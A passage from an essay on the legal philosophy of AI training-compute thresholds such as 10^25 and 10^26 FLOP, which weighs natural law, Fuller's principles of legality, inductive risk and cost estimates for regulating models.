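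Gardner adds that a law does not automatically settle a question that morality leaves open. If legislators choose an option that was never morally acceptable, the law deserves no respect for having settled the matter.

### Left or right, 16 or 18, 10 or 60 miles an hour

Which side of the road to drive on is the clearest case of a free choice, with only two options. Brownlee and Child say that a community could change its driving rules without any moral loss, because many rules would do equally well at specifying the duty to drive safely.

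A voting age draws a line on a continuum, because people mature gradually. Morality requires legislators to let adults take part in government and allows them to exclude small children, so they need a line somewhere in between. Moral reasons rule out 6 and 40 but leave open both Austria's 16 and Britain's 18. The choice between those two matters to 16- and 17-year-olds, whereas nobody has a similar stake in whether a country drives on the left or the right. The line is easier to accept because everyone it excludes will soon be old enough to vote, and everyone who votes had to wait too.

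A speed limit trades safety against time. Finnis (1990), in *Natural Law and Legal Reasoning*, asks whether it is fair to impose on others the risks of driving faster than 10 miles an hour. He thinks it is fair in our community, because by custom and law we have decided that those risks are not too great. If another community chose a limit of 10 and accepted the economic cost, we would have no rational ground for criticising it, because there is no common scale for weighing lives against journeys.

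The limit is not entirely arbitrary, because a footnote in the same article lists several things that should guide the choice. Human life and bodily safety always count. Facts about reaction times and the effects of impact on the body are relevant, and a community should be consistent with how it treats dangers unrelated to traffic. Once the community has chosen a limit, it also has a definite test for individuals. For example, someone who drives at 60 can't claim that the driver who hit him must have been negligent merely for exceeding 10.

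The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 is the least like the choice between driving on the left and driving on the right, because one developer can usefully evaluate its model whether or not others evaluate theirs. If Europe and California choose different numbers, companies have more paperwork, but each rule can still serve its purpose.

The voting age is a better comparison because compute, like age, is a proxy for a quality that comes by degrees. However, a 17-year-old turns 18, while a model just below the threshold stays there unless its developer trains it further. Developers can also choose how much compute to use, whereas teenagers cannot choose their age.

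The speed limit is the closest analogy to a compute threshold. A lower threshold means more checking, which takes money and time, and nobody can say whether that is worthwhile without first deciding how bad each kind of mistake would be. Developers, like drivers, can decide how near the limit to go. But legislators know far more about the dangers of speed than about those of compute. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so it carries 78% more at 40 miles an hour than at 30, and decades of accident records show how this affects pedestrians' injuries. Nobody has a comparable curve relating FLOP to harm.

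Drivers also run the risks they impose on others, and most are pedestrians for part of the day. For Finnis, the core of fairness is the Golden Rule, that we should not impose on others burdens we would refuse to accept from them. Because no common scale exists, people have to consult their own feelings about which burdens are too great, then apply the answer impartially. Most legislators can do this for traffic from experience. For AI, they have to imagine being both a developer with a delayed product and a stranger whom the product injures. Finnis's demand for consistency may help them more. A state that requires safety tests before new medicines go on sale or new aircraft carry passengers needs a reason to treat a comparable risk from an AI model differently.

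None of this shows whether the gap between the two thresholds is small enough for legislators to choose freely. Door heights of 7.1 and 7.2 feet differ by a little over 1%, whereas the two thresholds differ by a factor of ten. That ratio could be misleading, though, because the difference in danger is what matters. If ten times the compute makes a model only slightly more dangerous, legislators may be nearly as free as the architect. If models tend to acquire some dangerous ability between the two thresholds, such as guiding a novice in making a pathogen, the choice determines whether anybody has a legal duty to look for it.

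### Neighbours on either side of the line

A model trained with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP took about 2% more compute than one trained with 0.99 × 10^25, and a user could probably not tell them apart. Yet the provider of the larger model has all the duties that go with systemic risk, while the provider of the smaller one has none of them unless the Commission intervenes. This looks like a failure to treat like cases alike.

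A natural lawyer can reply that any line would have closely similar models on either side. If legislators moved the threshold to 1.02 × 10^25, these two models would receive the same treatment, but the same objection would apply to another pair. Finnis allows that different treatment can be fair when unavoidable limits on what we can do explain it, and the need to draw a line somewhere is such a limit.

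An open standard wouldn't remove the problem either. Officials deciding which models "pose a systemic risk" would also say yes to one model and no to another very like it, and two officials might disagree about the same model. Finnis believes law moves towards rules that people can identify by their source and apply by their published meaning, above all because each judge should treat the parties as nearly as possible as every other judge would.

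I find this convincing as a defence of having a line, but it doesn't justify attaching so many duties to it. Income tax has thresholds too, and in most systems a person who earns £1 above one of them pays the higher rate only on that pound. Legislators could likewise require more thorough evaluations as compute rises. The EU does this to a small extent, with documentation duties from 10^23 and safety duties from 10^25. A provider just over the line can still reasonably ask why its duties increase so sharply there, and the need to draw a line somewhere doesn't explain that.

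The reply also applies only to small differences between thresholds. A threshold can rise from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 116 steps of 2%, and although no single step is worth arguing about, the tenfold difference may be.

### Where the range ends

Suppose a safety campaigner thinks that a threshold of 10^26 leaves too many dangerous models unexamined, while the founder of a small AI company thinks that 10^25 burdens too many harmless ones. A legislator who tells them that both numbers lie within the reasonable range gives them no reason to accept this, because they disagree about where that range ends.

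Finnis makes much the same complaint about the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In his earlier work, Dworkin held that judges in hard cases should choose the morally soundest interpretation among those that fit existing law adequately. Finnis objects that Dworkin never specified how much fit was adequate, which made the task like searching for the funniest novel among those that are short "enough". To decide how much fit is enough, judges would need to consider fit and moral soundness again, and so on without end. A critic could likewise ask Finnis how reasonable a threshold has to be.

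One answer is that we can know something is outside a range without knowing exactly where the range ends. We can see that a one-foot-high door is too low for a hospital without working out the lowest acceptable height. Finnis claims only this much about hard legal cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, legal reasoning can often only separate two or three acceptable answers from an indefinitely large number of wrong ones. This reasoning rules out a threshold of 10^15 or 10^30, but the current debate is not about those numbers.

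Another answer is to let the legislature settle the ends of the range as well. Finnis describes political authority as "a technique for doing without unanimity", and on his view the campaigner and the founder would normally have to accept the result while they went on arguing against it, but they wouldn't have to accept that any of the options would have been fine. Unlike an architect choosing 7.1 feet over 7.2, legislators can make a mistake about where the range ends, so they owe people their reasons.

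The reasons for setting a compute threshold at a particular level would depend on the aim of the law. Below some level, models can't do the kind of harm that legislators want to prevent, so the duties burden developers and protect nobody. Above some other level, the law misses many of the models that legislators want to catch. New York's legislators are concerned with catastrophes, while the EU's are also concerned with harm to fundamental rights. Less capable models could probably do harm of the latter kind, which would push the range of suitable thresholds lower in Europe. A threshold of 10^25 may therefore be right for Europe and 10^26 for New York, but each legislature would have to connect its number with its aim to show this.

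### Common ground with the formal view, and where it stops

Natural lawyers agree with much of what people who defend thresholds on formal grounds say. They accept that nobody has to give a moral argument for choosing 10^25 over 1.1 × 10^25, that officials should apply the number without reopening the question, and that developers should respect it even if they would have chosen another. They also agree with legal positivists that the existence of a law depends on social facts, such as its enactment, and not on its merits. Finnis calls legal reasoning largely technical, since its job is to settle disputes definitely. He also shares Hayek's favourite example of a rule whose content matters little, which side of the road to drive on.

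Finnis disagrees with the formal view about what makes the rule binding. He values certainty because it helps people live together justly, so he thinks it can't excuse a rule that treats some of them unjustly. Aquinas held that a law can be unjust even when its makers intend the common good, if they distribute the burdens unfairly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought such a law does not bind in conscience, although people may have to comply with it where open disobedience would cause disorder.

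This question would remain even if legislators had a perfect measure of danger. Suppose they used it to require the same $10 million evaluation from a university laboratory as from a company with $500 million in yearly revenue. The rule would be certain, easy to prove and accurate, so even the modest version of the formal view would give no reason to reject it. Aquinas would at least have questioned it, since he thought that the law should not place the same burdens on children as on adults. New York's legislators avoid this result with their revenue threshold and their exemption for academic research, but a university's model could be as dangerous as a company's.

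Natural lawyers also can't treat the number as permanently settled. A country can drive on the left for centuries, but a compute threshold stays within the range morality permits only while compute remains a fair guide to danger. If developers can reach the same capabilities with far less training compute, as Ansari argues, legislators have a moral duty to reconsider the 10^25 line, even though it remains just as certain and easy to prove.

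## Whether predictability is itself a moral reason

Finnis values certainty for a moral reason, but defenders of the formal view think legislators can cite certainty as a reason for a numerical threshold without taking a moral position. Suppose a legislature says it put a compute threshold in its AI law, instead of an open standard, only so that developers would know which rules applied to them.

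Legal philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether predictability can be a reason without moral content. Their debate is about the rule of law, the ideal that people in power should act within established public rules instead of deciding as they please. Predictability is a large part of that ideal, which both sides agree is valuable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016). One side thinks rulers who govern predictably already treat their subjects as they morally should, at least in one respect. The other thinks predictability makes laws effective, including bad ones.

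### Fuller's eight requirements

Lon Fuller defined law as "the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules". In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he tells a fable about a king named Rex who fails at this enterprise in eight ways. Rex first decides each case without any rules. He then writes a code but keeps it secret, and his later codes are impossible to understand or to obey. Each failure corresponds to a requirement that lawmakers have to meet. Fuller wasn't writing about AI, so the AI examples on the right are hypothetical.

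| Requirement | What lawmakers should do | How an AI law could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Govern by rules, not by separate orders | A minister picks the developers who must assess their models, without any criteria |
| Publicity | Tell people what the rules are | The regulator keeps the compute threshold secret |
| Prospectivity | Make rules for future conduct | A law of 2026 fines a developer for not reporting a model in 2022 |
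| Clarity | Write rules that people can understand | The law covers "large-scale operations" and never defines them |
| Consistency | Avoid rules that contradict each other | One article requires developers to publish their safety tests and another forbids it |
| Practicability | Require only what people can do | The developer of a freely downloadable model must delete every copy in the world |
| Stability | Avoid changing the rules too often | The threshold changes every month, while a training run takes three |
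| Congruence | Apply the rules as written | Officials overlook a model above the line because its developer has friends in government |

Fuller thought that a system that fails completely on any one of his eight principles of legality is not a legal system at all, but he otherwise treated compliance as a matter of degree. A compute threshold can do well on most of the principles. Its obvious weakness is stability, since the Commission has to keep the number up to date.

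The secret threshold shows why it is hard to treat the eight requirements as mere tips for effective government. A regulator could have a good reason to keep the number secret, because developers who don't know it can't stop just below it, while officials can still apply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a secret law can work well enough as an instruction to officials, though it gives no notice to the people it binds. (Tax authorities keep some of their criteria for choosing whom to audit secret, but taxpayers' duties are public.) If publishing the number makes the law less effective, and we still think the state has to publish it, our reason must be something other than effectiveness.

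Fuller's reason was respect for people as responsible agents. Anyone who governs by rules has to assume that people can understand rules, follow them and answer for their failures. A government that punishes people under a secret or retroactive rule shows indifference to their ability to direct their own lives. Fuller believed that once we stop seeing people as capable of responsible action, "we no longer judge a man, we act upon him" (reprinted in the Catholic University of America's *Lon Fuller on "The View of Man Implicit in Legal Morality"*). The developer fined in 2026 for its silence in 2022 is treated this way, because it could not have complied at the time.

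Fuller also saw a kind of exchange between government and citizen. The government lays down rules and in effect assures people that it will judge them by those rules. Officials who then apply some other rule break faith with everyone who relied on the assurance. According to Bennett, in *Leaving the Hart-Fuller Debate and Reclaiming Fuller*, the legal theorist Kristen Rundle makes human agency the key to Fuller's whole theory. That seems the best way to defend the theory.

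It is less clear how much of this applies to compute thresholds, because the developers are mostly companies. A company can plan and comply, but it has no dignity that a retroactive fine could insult. Its directors and engineers do have dignity, and they may face blame or lose their jobs if the company breaks a rule they couldn't have known about. Fuller's argument therefore has some force here, though less than in criminal law, where someone who breaks an obscure rule may go to prison. It also supports any clear threshold equally, so it gives legislators no reason to choose one over another.

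### Habermas's argument against Weber

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas reaches a related conclusion in his 1986 Tanner Lectures, *Law and Morality*. Weber had held that modern law makes the exercise of power legitimate through its own formal rationality, with no help from morality. Habermas takes the formal properties that Weber had in mind and asks of each whether it could do this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

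1. If legal form can make power legitimate without morality, at least one of its formal properties must be able to do so without a moral premise.
2. One property is predictability, which courts and officials provide by applying rules strictly. But predictability competes with other values, such as a fair distribution of opportunities. Its usefulness to a market economy doesn't show that it should win, and to decide when it should, people have to judge which of the competing interests everyone could accept.
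3. Another is generality. General rules leave individuals free to pursue their own interests, but this would make the rules legitimate only if everyone had equal access to the market's opportunities, and if no better way of organising society existed. The better argument for general rules is that they treat like cases alike, which is a moral principle.
4. The last is the orderly system that legal scholars make out of the law. Precise and consistent laws can still be unjustified. Since legislators can change any law at will, people need to be able to defend the changes by principles they find acceptable, and scholars' work helps only as far as it meets that need.
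5. So the formal properties make power legitimate only in combination with moral principles, and only under suitable social conditions.

Habermas cites the nineteenth-century workers' movements as historical evidence. The classes that gained most from the states closest to Weber's model saw those states as legitimate, but many workers did not.

Fuller thought that governing people predictably is one way of respecting them. Habermas makes the narrower argument that anyone who ranks predictability above other goods makes a moral judgement. This could be true even if predictability were only a convenience. Legislators who prefer a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to a standard such as "models that pose a systemic risk" accept that some dangerous models will fall below the line. They may be right to accept this, but the ease of applying the threshold can't show that they are.

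A defender of the formal view can reply that Habermas has shown nothing about cases where no other value competes with certainty. This reply seems right for the choice between neighbouring numbers such as 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^25, but not for the choice between a number and an open standard, or between 10^25 and 10^26, because people stand to gain or lose protection in those cases.

A second essay, Habermas's *How is legitimacy made possible via legality?*, explains why he thinks the problem is a modern one. Medieval rulers issued decrees under a sacred law that they could not change, and their right to rule depended on respecting it. When that belief faded, legislators could change any law they liked, and legal positivists concluded that law needed no replacement for the old authority. One version, which Habermas associates with Hans Kelsen, relied on the form of law alone. Habermas objects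 that if law has no connection to justice beyond the legislator's decision, it loses the authority that distinguishes it from a ruler's commands. If the Commission raised its compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, for example, a provider or a worried citizen could reasonably ask why. The need for some number would not justify the change, because the old threshold already met that need.

### Poisoners, sharp knives and tyrants

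The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that Fuller had confused morality with efficiency. In a 1965 review of Fuller's book, he argued that poisoning has principles too, such as avoiding poisons that make the victim vomit, but that nobody would call these the morality of poisoning. Hart had already written that respect for the principles of legality was compatible with "very great iniquity". Waldron (2008), in *Positivism and Legality*, contends that Hart never gave Fuller a clear reply, since he sometimes suggests that legality has moral significance and elsewhere scorns the idea.

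Joseph Raz, another legal positivist, illustrates the efficiency view in "The Rule of Law and Its Virtue" (1977) by comparing law to a knife. Sharpness makes a knife useful to both a surgeon and a murderer. In the same way, clear and stable rules are good at guiding people, whatever the lawmaker's purpose. California uses 10^26 operations to identify developers that should guard against catastrophes. A government that wanted to let only its political allies train large models could use the same number just as effectively.

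Raz nevertheless agreed with much of what Fuller said about dignity. He wrote that law should treat people as "persons capable of planning and plotting their future". To reconcile this with his positivism, he argued that a legal system needs so little respect for the rule of law in order to exist that this minimum has no moral importance. He also argued that the value of the rule of law is negative, because it only prevents evils that law itself makes possible. Similarly, a factory that filters its smoke leaves its neighbours better off than if the smoke were unfiltered, but no better off than if the factory had never been built.

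If Raz was right about this, legal certainty cannot be the reason for having AI duties at all. If a legislature passes no AI law, developers can be certain that they have no duties under one. Certainty matters only when a legislature already has some other reason to impose duties and has to decide how to write them.

Raz revised his account of the rule of law about forty years later, in "The Law's Own Virtue". Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship reviews, describes the earlier account as narrow and formal. On the later one, quoted in Double Aspect's *Lost Virtue* (2018), the rule of law tends to ensure that a government acts with "the manifest intention of serving the interests of the governed". Honest mistakes about those interests don't violate it, so a threshold that legislators set too high in good faith would pass. But nobody can tell from the figure 10^25 whether legislators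 chose it to protect the public or to spare a friendly company. On Raz's later view, they would need to show their reasons as well as the number.

Hart's argument depends on the claim that wicked rulers can have good reasons to govern by clear and stable rules. Finnis doubts this because he thinks the discipline of law makes sense only for rulers who value fairness and respect for persons, which a tyrant by definition does not. Matthew Kramer replied (*In Defense of Legal Positivism*, 1999) that self-interest is enough. A tyrant has to tell millions of people what to do and keep thousands of officials working together, which is hard to do without public rules. People also have much less reason to obey a tyrant if the police are as likely to arrest the obedient as the disobedient.

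Nigel Simmonds, who defends Fuller in *Law as a Moral Idea* (2007), thinks this explains why tyrants use rules but not why they would keep strictly to them. Suppose a dictatorship jails half of the people who break its rules and none of those who obey. Obedience then reduces the risk of jail by 50 percentage points. If the police also jail one obedient person in a hundred for criticizing the government, obedience still reduces the risk by 49 points. The regime has kept almost all of the incentive to obey and frightened its critics into silence. On these figures, a ruler who cares only about power should add some lawless violence to the rules.

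Kramer's side can answer that people who see innocent neighbours disappear may badly overestimate the danger and stop believing that obedience protects them. Police who can jail people without following rules may also start jailing people over personal grudges. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies between regimes. Either way, the ruler's motives can't settle whether predictability has moral value, because people can treat others honestly out of self-interest, as a shopkeeper does when he gives the right change only to keep his customers.

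Simmonds's second argument is that rule by law gives its subjects a form of liberty, whatever the content of the rules. If a regime uses force only against people who break its published rules, everyone has some choices that do not depend on an official's goodwill. A slave with a kind master might have more options in practice, but the master could withdraw any of them at any time. This is a good reply to Raz, because the victim of a stabbing gains nothing from the sharpness of the knife, while the subject of a harsh but law-abiding government is better off than the subject of a harsh and lawless one.

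Fuller made the bolder claim that legality tends to make the content of laws better. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), his reply to Hart, he argued that "coherence and goodness have more affinity than coherence and evil", and that even the worst regimes hesitate to write cruelty into law. He also thought that laws with wicked aims are often hard to write clearly, and gave the example of South African legislators, who struggled to define race in their race laws. Positivists counter that apartheid and American slave law were both well drafted and monstrous.

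The positivists have the stronger argument on this point. Oklahoma's literacy-test exemption was public, clear and easy to apply because its drafters used a date as a proxy for race. A follower of Fuller could object that the date guided nobody's conduct, since nobody could change whether an ancestor had been able to vote in 1866. But nobody can change their age either, and few people think a voting age insults teenagers' agency. Compute thresholds also use a number as a proxy, for a much better purpose, but the number's clarity is not what makes the purpose better.

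### The right to argue back

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher at New York University, thinks both sides have concentrated too much on the form of rules. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, he observes that people who demand the rule of law usually want something other than rules of a certain form. In Pakistan they wanted judges whom the government couldn't dismiss, and the detainees at Guantanamo Bay wanted a hearing. Fuller's list contains almost nothing about courts. A secret tribunal that never heard the accused could satisfy most of it by accurately applying public, clear and stable rules.

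Waldron therefore adds procedural requirements for any case in which a government imposes a penalty, stigma or serious loss. They include an impartial tribunal, a lawyer, the chance to present evidence and to argue about what the law means, and reasons that respond to those arguments. He bases these requirements on dignity, as Fuller did with his own list. He says applying a rule to people is unlike deciding what to do about "a rabid animal or a dilapidated house", because people have a point of view on their own case and can explain themselves.

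This is in tension with bright-line rules. If a party can argue about how a rule fits the rest of the law or what its purpose requires, it may persuade the tribunal, and then other people can no longer be sure what the rule means. Waldron admits this and says that the ideal of the rule of law supports both certainty and the opportunity to argue. He also denies that respect for people requires rigid rules. Lawmakers who tell people to act reasonably trust them to think for themselves, whereas lawmakers who set a number trust them only to recognise a rule and apply it.

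Under a compute threshold with no exceptions, a developer could dispute the count of operations, but evidence that its model was harmless would be irrelevant. The exception in Article 52(2) gives up some certainty so that providers can present their side. It is debatable whether classification as a model with systemic risk amounts to a "serious loss". Classification costs money and may worry customers, but it is far less severe than detention at Guantanamo.

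Waldron thinks general questions belong to the legislature, and his requirements apply when officials use the resulting rule against someone in particular. So he wouldn't conclude that legislators should avoid numbers or that courts should choose them. But he does undermine the idea that a rule is better the less there is to discuss. He points out that someone who insists on knowing the rules in advance is unlikely to accept an accusation meekly, so an argument for fixed rules based on free people's wish to know where they stand also has to allow for their wish to object.

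*Faces of the Rule of Law* (Waldron, 2023) separates Fuller's requirements from the demand that the state obey its own laws. A government could publish an exact threshold for companies and apply it faithfully, yet ignore every safety rule in its own laboratories. Companies could predict how such a government would treat them, but few people would say it followed the rule of law.

### What a predictable but outdated threshold is worth

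Defenders of the formal view might reply that predictability is an economic good, neither moral nor merely a means to some other aim. Developers do waste less money when they know their duties, and regulators spend less on disputes. But someone still has to decide how much risk other people should bear for those savings. A legislator who decides that lower planning costs for developers are worth a few more unexamined models has made a moral judgement, whether or not it is a good one.

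The dispute between Hart and Fuller would matter most if the compute threshold stopped identifying dangerous models. Suppose Ansari's worry comes true, and developers can reach dangerous capabilities with 10^24 FLOP while most models trained with 10^25 are harmless. The European threshold would be as predictable as it is today. If predictability has only instrumental value, it would no longer benefit the public and might do harm, because anyone who wanted to avoid scrutiny would know how. The Commission would have no reason to keep the threshold except to avoid the effort and expense of replacing it.

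If Fuller and Simmonds are right, some value would remain. Developers would have hired people and planned training runs in reliance on the published rule, and the state would owe them notice before changing it. They would have a claim to time to adjust, though not to keep the old number forever. This claim is a moral one, so anyone who relies on it to defend the threshold has given up on a purely formal justification. It must also be weighed against other moral claims. If the Commission delayed the new threshold by two years so that developers could adjust, people exposed to dangerous models below the old line would bear the risk in the meantime, and predictability alone couldn't justify that.

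## The case that every cut-off weighs one group's losses against another's

A legislature that keeps an outdated threshold to spare developers trouble imposes a risk on other people. Some philosophers of science would say much the same about a new threshold. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, so a lower threshold places a greater burden on developers of harmless models, while a higher one leaves other people with more of the risk. On this view, whoever picks the number makes a moral judgement about how to weigh one loss against the other, even if they don't think of it as one.

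### How sure is sure enough

In the 1950s most philosophers of science agreed that values affect which problems scientists study, but they thought values had no business in deciding whether a hypothesis was acceptable. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, disagreed. He didn't rely on the familiar point that scientists are human and have biases, which his opponents could dismiss as a failure to do science properly. His argument was about a step that no scientist can skip:

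1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ordinary ethical sense of "bad".
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

We would want far more confidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before the first atomic explosion, that they wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

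The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the problem inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applies it to laboratory studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Animals develop cancer both with and without the chemical, so toxicologists have to decide how large a difference between the two groups counts as an effect. A stricter test of statistical significance produces fewer false positives (harmless chemicals that look harmful) but more false negatives (harmful ones that look harmless).

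Suppose toxicologists test 1,000 chemicals, of which 100 cause cancer, and their tests catch 80 of the carcinogens at the customary 5% significance level but only 60 at a 1% level. Of the 900 harmless chemicals, about 45 will look harmful by chance at the 5% level and about 9 at the 1% level. The stricter level therefore avoids about 36 false alarms but misses 20 more carcinogens, so it is better only if missing a carcinogen is less than 1.8 times as bad as raising a false alarm. Nobody can determine from statistics how bad each error is. The toxicologists could reduce both kinds of error by testing more animals, but that would cost more money.

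For Douglas, values affect how much evidence to ask for but are never evidence themselves. A toxicologist who would hate to see a chemical banned has no extra reason to believe it is safe. Likewise, legislators who fear a catastrophe can consistently choose a low compute threshold while believing that most models above it are harmless. Proving that most of them are harmless therefore does not by itself show that the threshold is too low.

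### Leaving the weighing to someone else

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) accepted Rudner's reasoning but concluded that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. They should instead state how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do.

Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician wants to know whether to give it to children, and a veterinarian wants to know whether to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. If so, a laboratory that declares the batch safe or unsafe will give either the physician or the veterinarian the wrong advice, whereas a probability is useful to both.

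Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and had to decide that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he called the objection one of the weightiest difficulties for his view, since the view presupposes a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable. He also admitted that his view looks nothing like ordinary science, because physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws without a degree of confidence.

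More recent defenders of value-free science drop the demand for exact probabilities. They say a scientist can weaken a claim, or state its assumptions, until nobody could reasonably doubt it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has similarly told its authors to give an order of magnitude when they can't defend a range for some quantity. An AI researcher might likewise report that somewhere between one in a thousand and one in ten models of a certain size could help a novice make a pathogen. This claim is weaker than "models of this size are dangerous", but the researcher can defend it without deciding how bad a mistake would be.

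Douglas objects that scientists make risky choices long before they report a result. They choose a method, decide what to do with ambiguous data and rely on background assumptions, and the people who use the result may never hear about these choices. In the pathogen example, the researcher must decide how many attempts each model gets and whether a half-correct protocol counts as help. A researcher could report the results under every choice, but the range might be too wide to be useful, and somebody would have to decide which choices were too far-fetched to include.

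Philosophers still disagree about how far scientists can avoid value judgements, but legislators can't hand those judgements to somebody else, as Jeffrey's argument lets scientists do. The laboratory can leave the decision about the vaccine to the physician, who then has to inject the child or not. In AI regulation the legislature is in the physician's position, because a law has to apply to a given model or not apply to it. People who think that experts should stick to probabilities therefore have even less reason to regard a compute threshold as a matter for experts.

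### A formula for the cut-off

Jeffrey's paper illustrates the arithmetic that legislators need with an example about ice skating. Someone thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break, and minds getting wet as much as they enjoy skating. Multiplying how much each outcome matters to them by its relative likelihood gives 4 × 1 for skating and 1 × 1 for getting wet, so they should try the ice. If they minded getting wet five times as much, the comparison would be 4 against 5 and they should stay on the bank, even though they think the ice is just as likely to hold.

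Now let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous. Let *M* be the cost of missing a dangerous model, meaning the harm that regulation would have prevented. Let *N* be the cost of regulating a harmless model needlessly, which includes the evaluations, the delay and whatever the model's users lose by waiting. Count correct decisions as costing nothing. Then:

- Leaving the model alone has an expected cost of *p* × *M*.
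- Regulating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *N*.

Regulation is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *N*. The two sides are equal when *p*(*N* + *M*) = *N*, so the cut-off probability is

*p*\* = *N* / (*N* + *M*).

The cut-off depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If both are equally bad, legislators should regulate models that are more likely than not to be dangerous. If missing a dangerous model is 9 times as bad as burdening a harmless one, the cut-off is a 10% chance of danger, and if it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%. At the 1% cut-off, 99 out of every 100 models right at the line are harmless, and regulating them is still no worse than leaving them alone.

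To turn a cut-off probability into a number of operations, legislators would have to know how danger rises with compute. Nobody knows this, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has a 1% chance of being dangerous and one trained with 10^26 FLOP has a 10% chance. Legislators who consider missing a dangerous model 99 times as bad as needlessly burdening a safe one should set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and those who consider it 9 times as bad should set it at 10^26. The two groups could agree on every fact about AI and still choose thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

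The table adds a second, more optimistic view of the facts. Its other values are based on the assumption that the probability of danger rises in proportion to compute, which can't hold indefinitely.

| How much worse a miss is than a needless burden | Cut-off probability | Threshold if *p* is 1% at 10^25 FLOP | Threshold if *p* is 0.1% at 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10% | 10^26 | 10^27 |
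| 99 times | 1% | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 10^24 | 10^25 |

One legislator could choose a threshold of 10^26 operations because she cares less about missed dangers, and another because he thinks AI models are less dangerous. Nobody can tell from the number alone which reason led to a law, so Californian legislators may care about victims as much as European ones do, even though their threshold is higher. Rudner thought that scientists come closer to objectivity by stating the value judgements they make. Legislators could do the same by publishing their estimate of the danger and the weight they gave to each kind of mistake.

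The formula also clarifies what a natural lawyer might mean by a reasonable range. If reasonable people can weigh a miss from 9 to 99 times as heavily as a needless burden, then on the first set of figures every threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 is reasonable. People who disagree about where the range ends are then disagreeing about which weights are reasonable, which is at least easier to discuss than FLOP.

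A legislator might object that she has no idea what *p* is. Jeffrey discusses a rule for this situation from the statistician Abraham Wald, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is less bad. The worst result of leaving a model alone is *M* and the worst result of regulating it is *N*. If a missed danger is worse than a needless evaluation, a legislator who follows Wald's rule will regulate every model, including a student's homework. Jeffrey thought the rule far too pessimistic as a general policy, though he granted that maximum caution is sometimes wise and that nobody had explained when. To exempt the student, the legislator has to say that the danger is negligible, which is a rough estimate of *p*.

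A more serious objection is that the formula adds up losses regardless of who bears them. The company that pays for a needless evaluation hopes to profit from its model, while the people a dangerous model might injure had no say in building it. Counting those people's losses more heavily would correct for this, but then *M* is partly a judgement about fairness. Finnis would reject the common scale altogether, as he rejects one for weighing lives against journeys when a community sets a speed limit. He is probably right that few legislators have any ratio in mind. But if no scale exists, no expert can calculate the right threshold, and legislators still have to choose which people bear which losses.

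### Who is caught at each number

In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worked out what the two thresholds meant in money. According to Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, an H100, then the newest chip from the manufacturer Nvidia, performs about 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second if it runs at 40% of its peak speed. Reaching 10^26 operations takes nearly 35 million hours of work by one such chip, or about $69 million at $2 an hour. He added half as much again for bugs and failed runs, which gave about $104 million for 10^26 and $10.4 million for 10^25. (New York's earlier requirement of $100 million in computing cost was close to his larger figure.)

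Clark thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but many companies had spent more than $10 million, including, he guessed, the French developer Mistral. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

Clark's figures are now dated, and they depend heavily on his assumptions. A 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, allows a rough check. The study, *Training Compute Thresholds* by Alexander Erben and three co-authors, has the same main title as Heim and Koessler's paper. It puts the H100's peak at close to 10^15 operations a second in the number format that most developers report using, which is half the speed Clark assumed, and typical efficiency at 20% to 60%. With Clark's hourly price and his allowance for failures, 10^25 FLOP would cost between about $14 million and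 $42 million, and 10^26 between about $140 million and $420 million. These costs would fall in proportion to the price per chip-hour, so smaller companies can afford the same number of operations as computing gets cheaper.

A needless burden is heavier for a smaller company. Suppose the duties cost a developer $2 million. On Clark's figures, this would add about 19% to the computing bill for a model at the European line of 10^25 FLOP, but less than 2% for a model at the American line of 10^26. Legislators who choose the lower line impose the same cost on firms with less money to pay it, and some of those firms might decide not to build the model. If legislators choose the higher line, people affected by a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP have to rely on its developer's goodwill and on whatever general law covers the harm.

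Nobody knew in advance how many models each threshold would cover. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would be above 10^25 FLOP at three dates, the last in August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. A small regulator could examine 25 models closely, but not 2,007.

### The ten to twenty most advanced models

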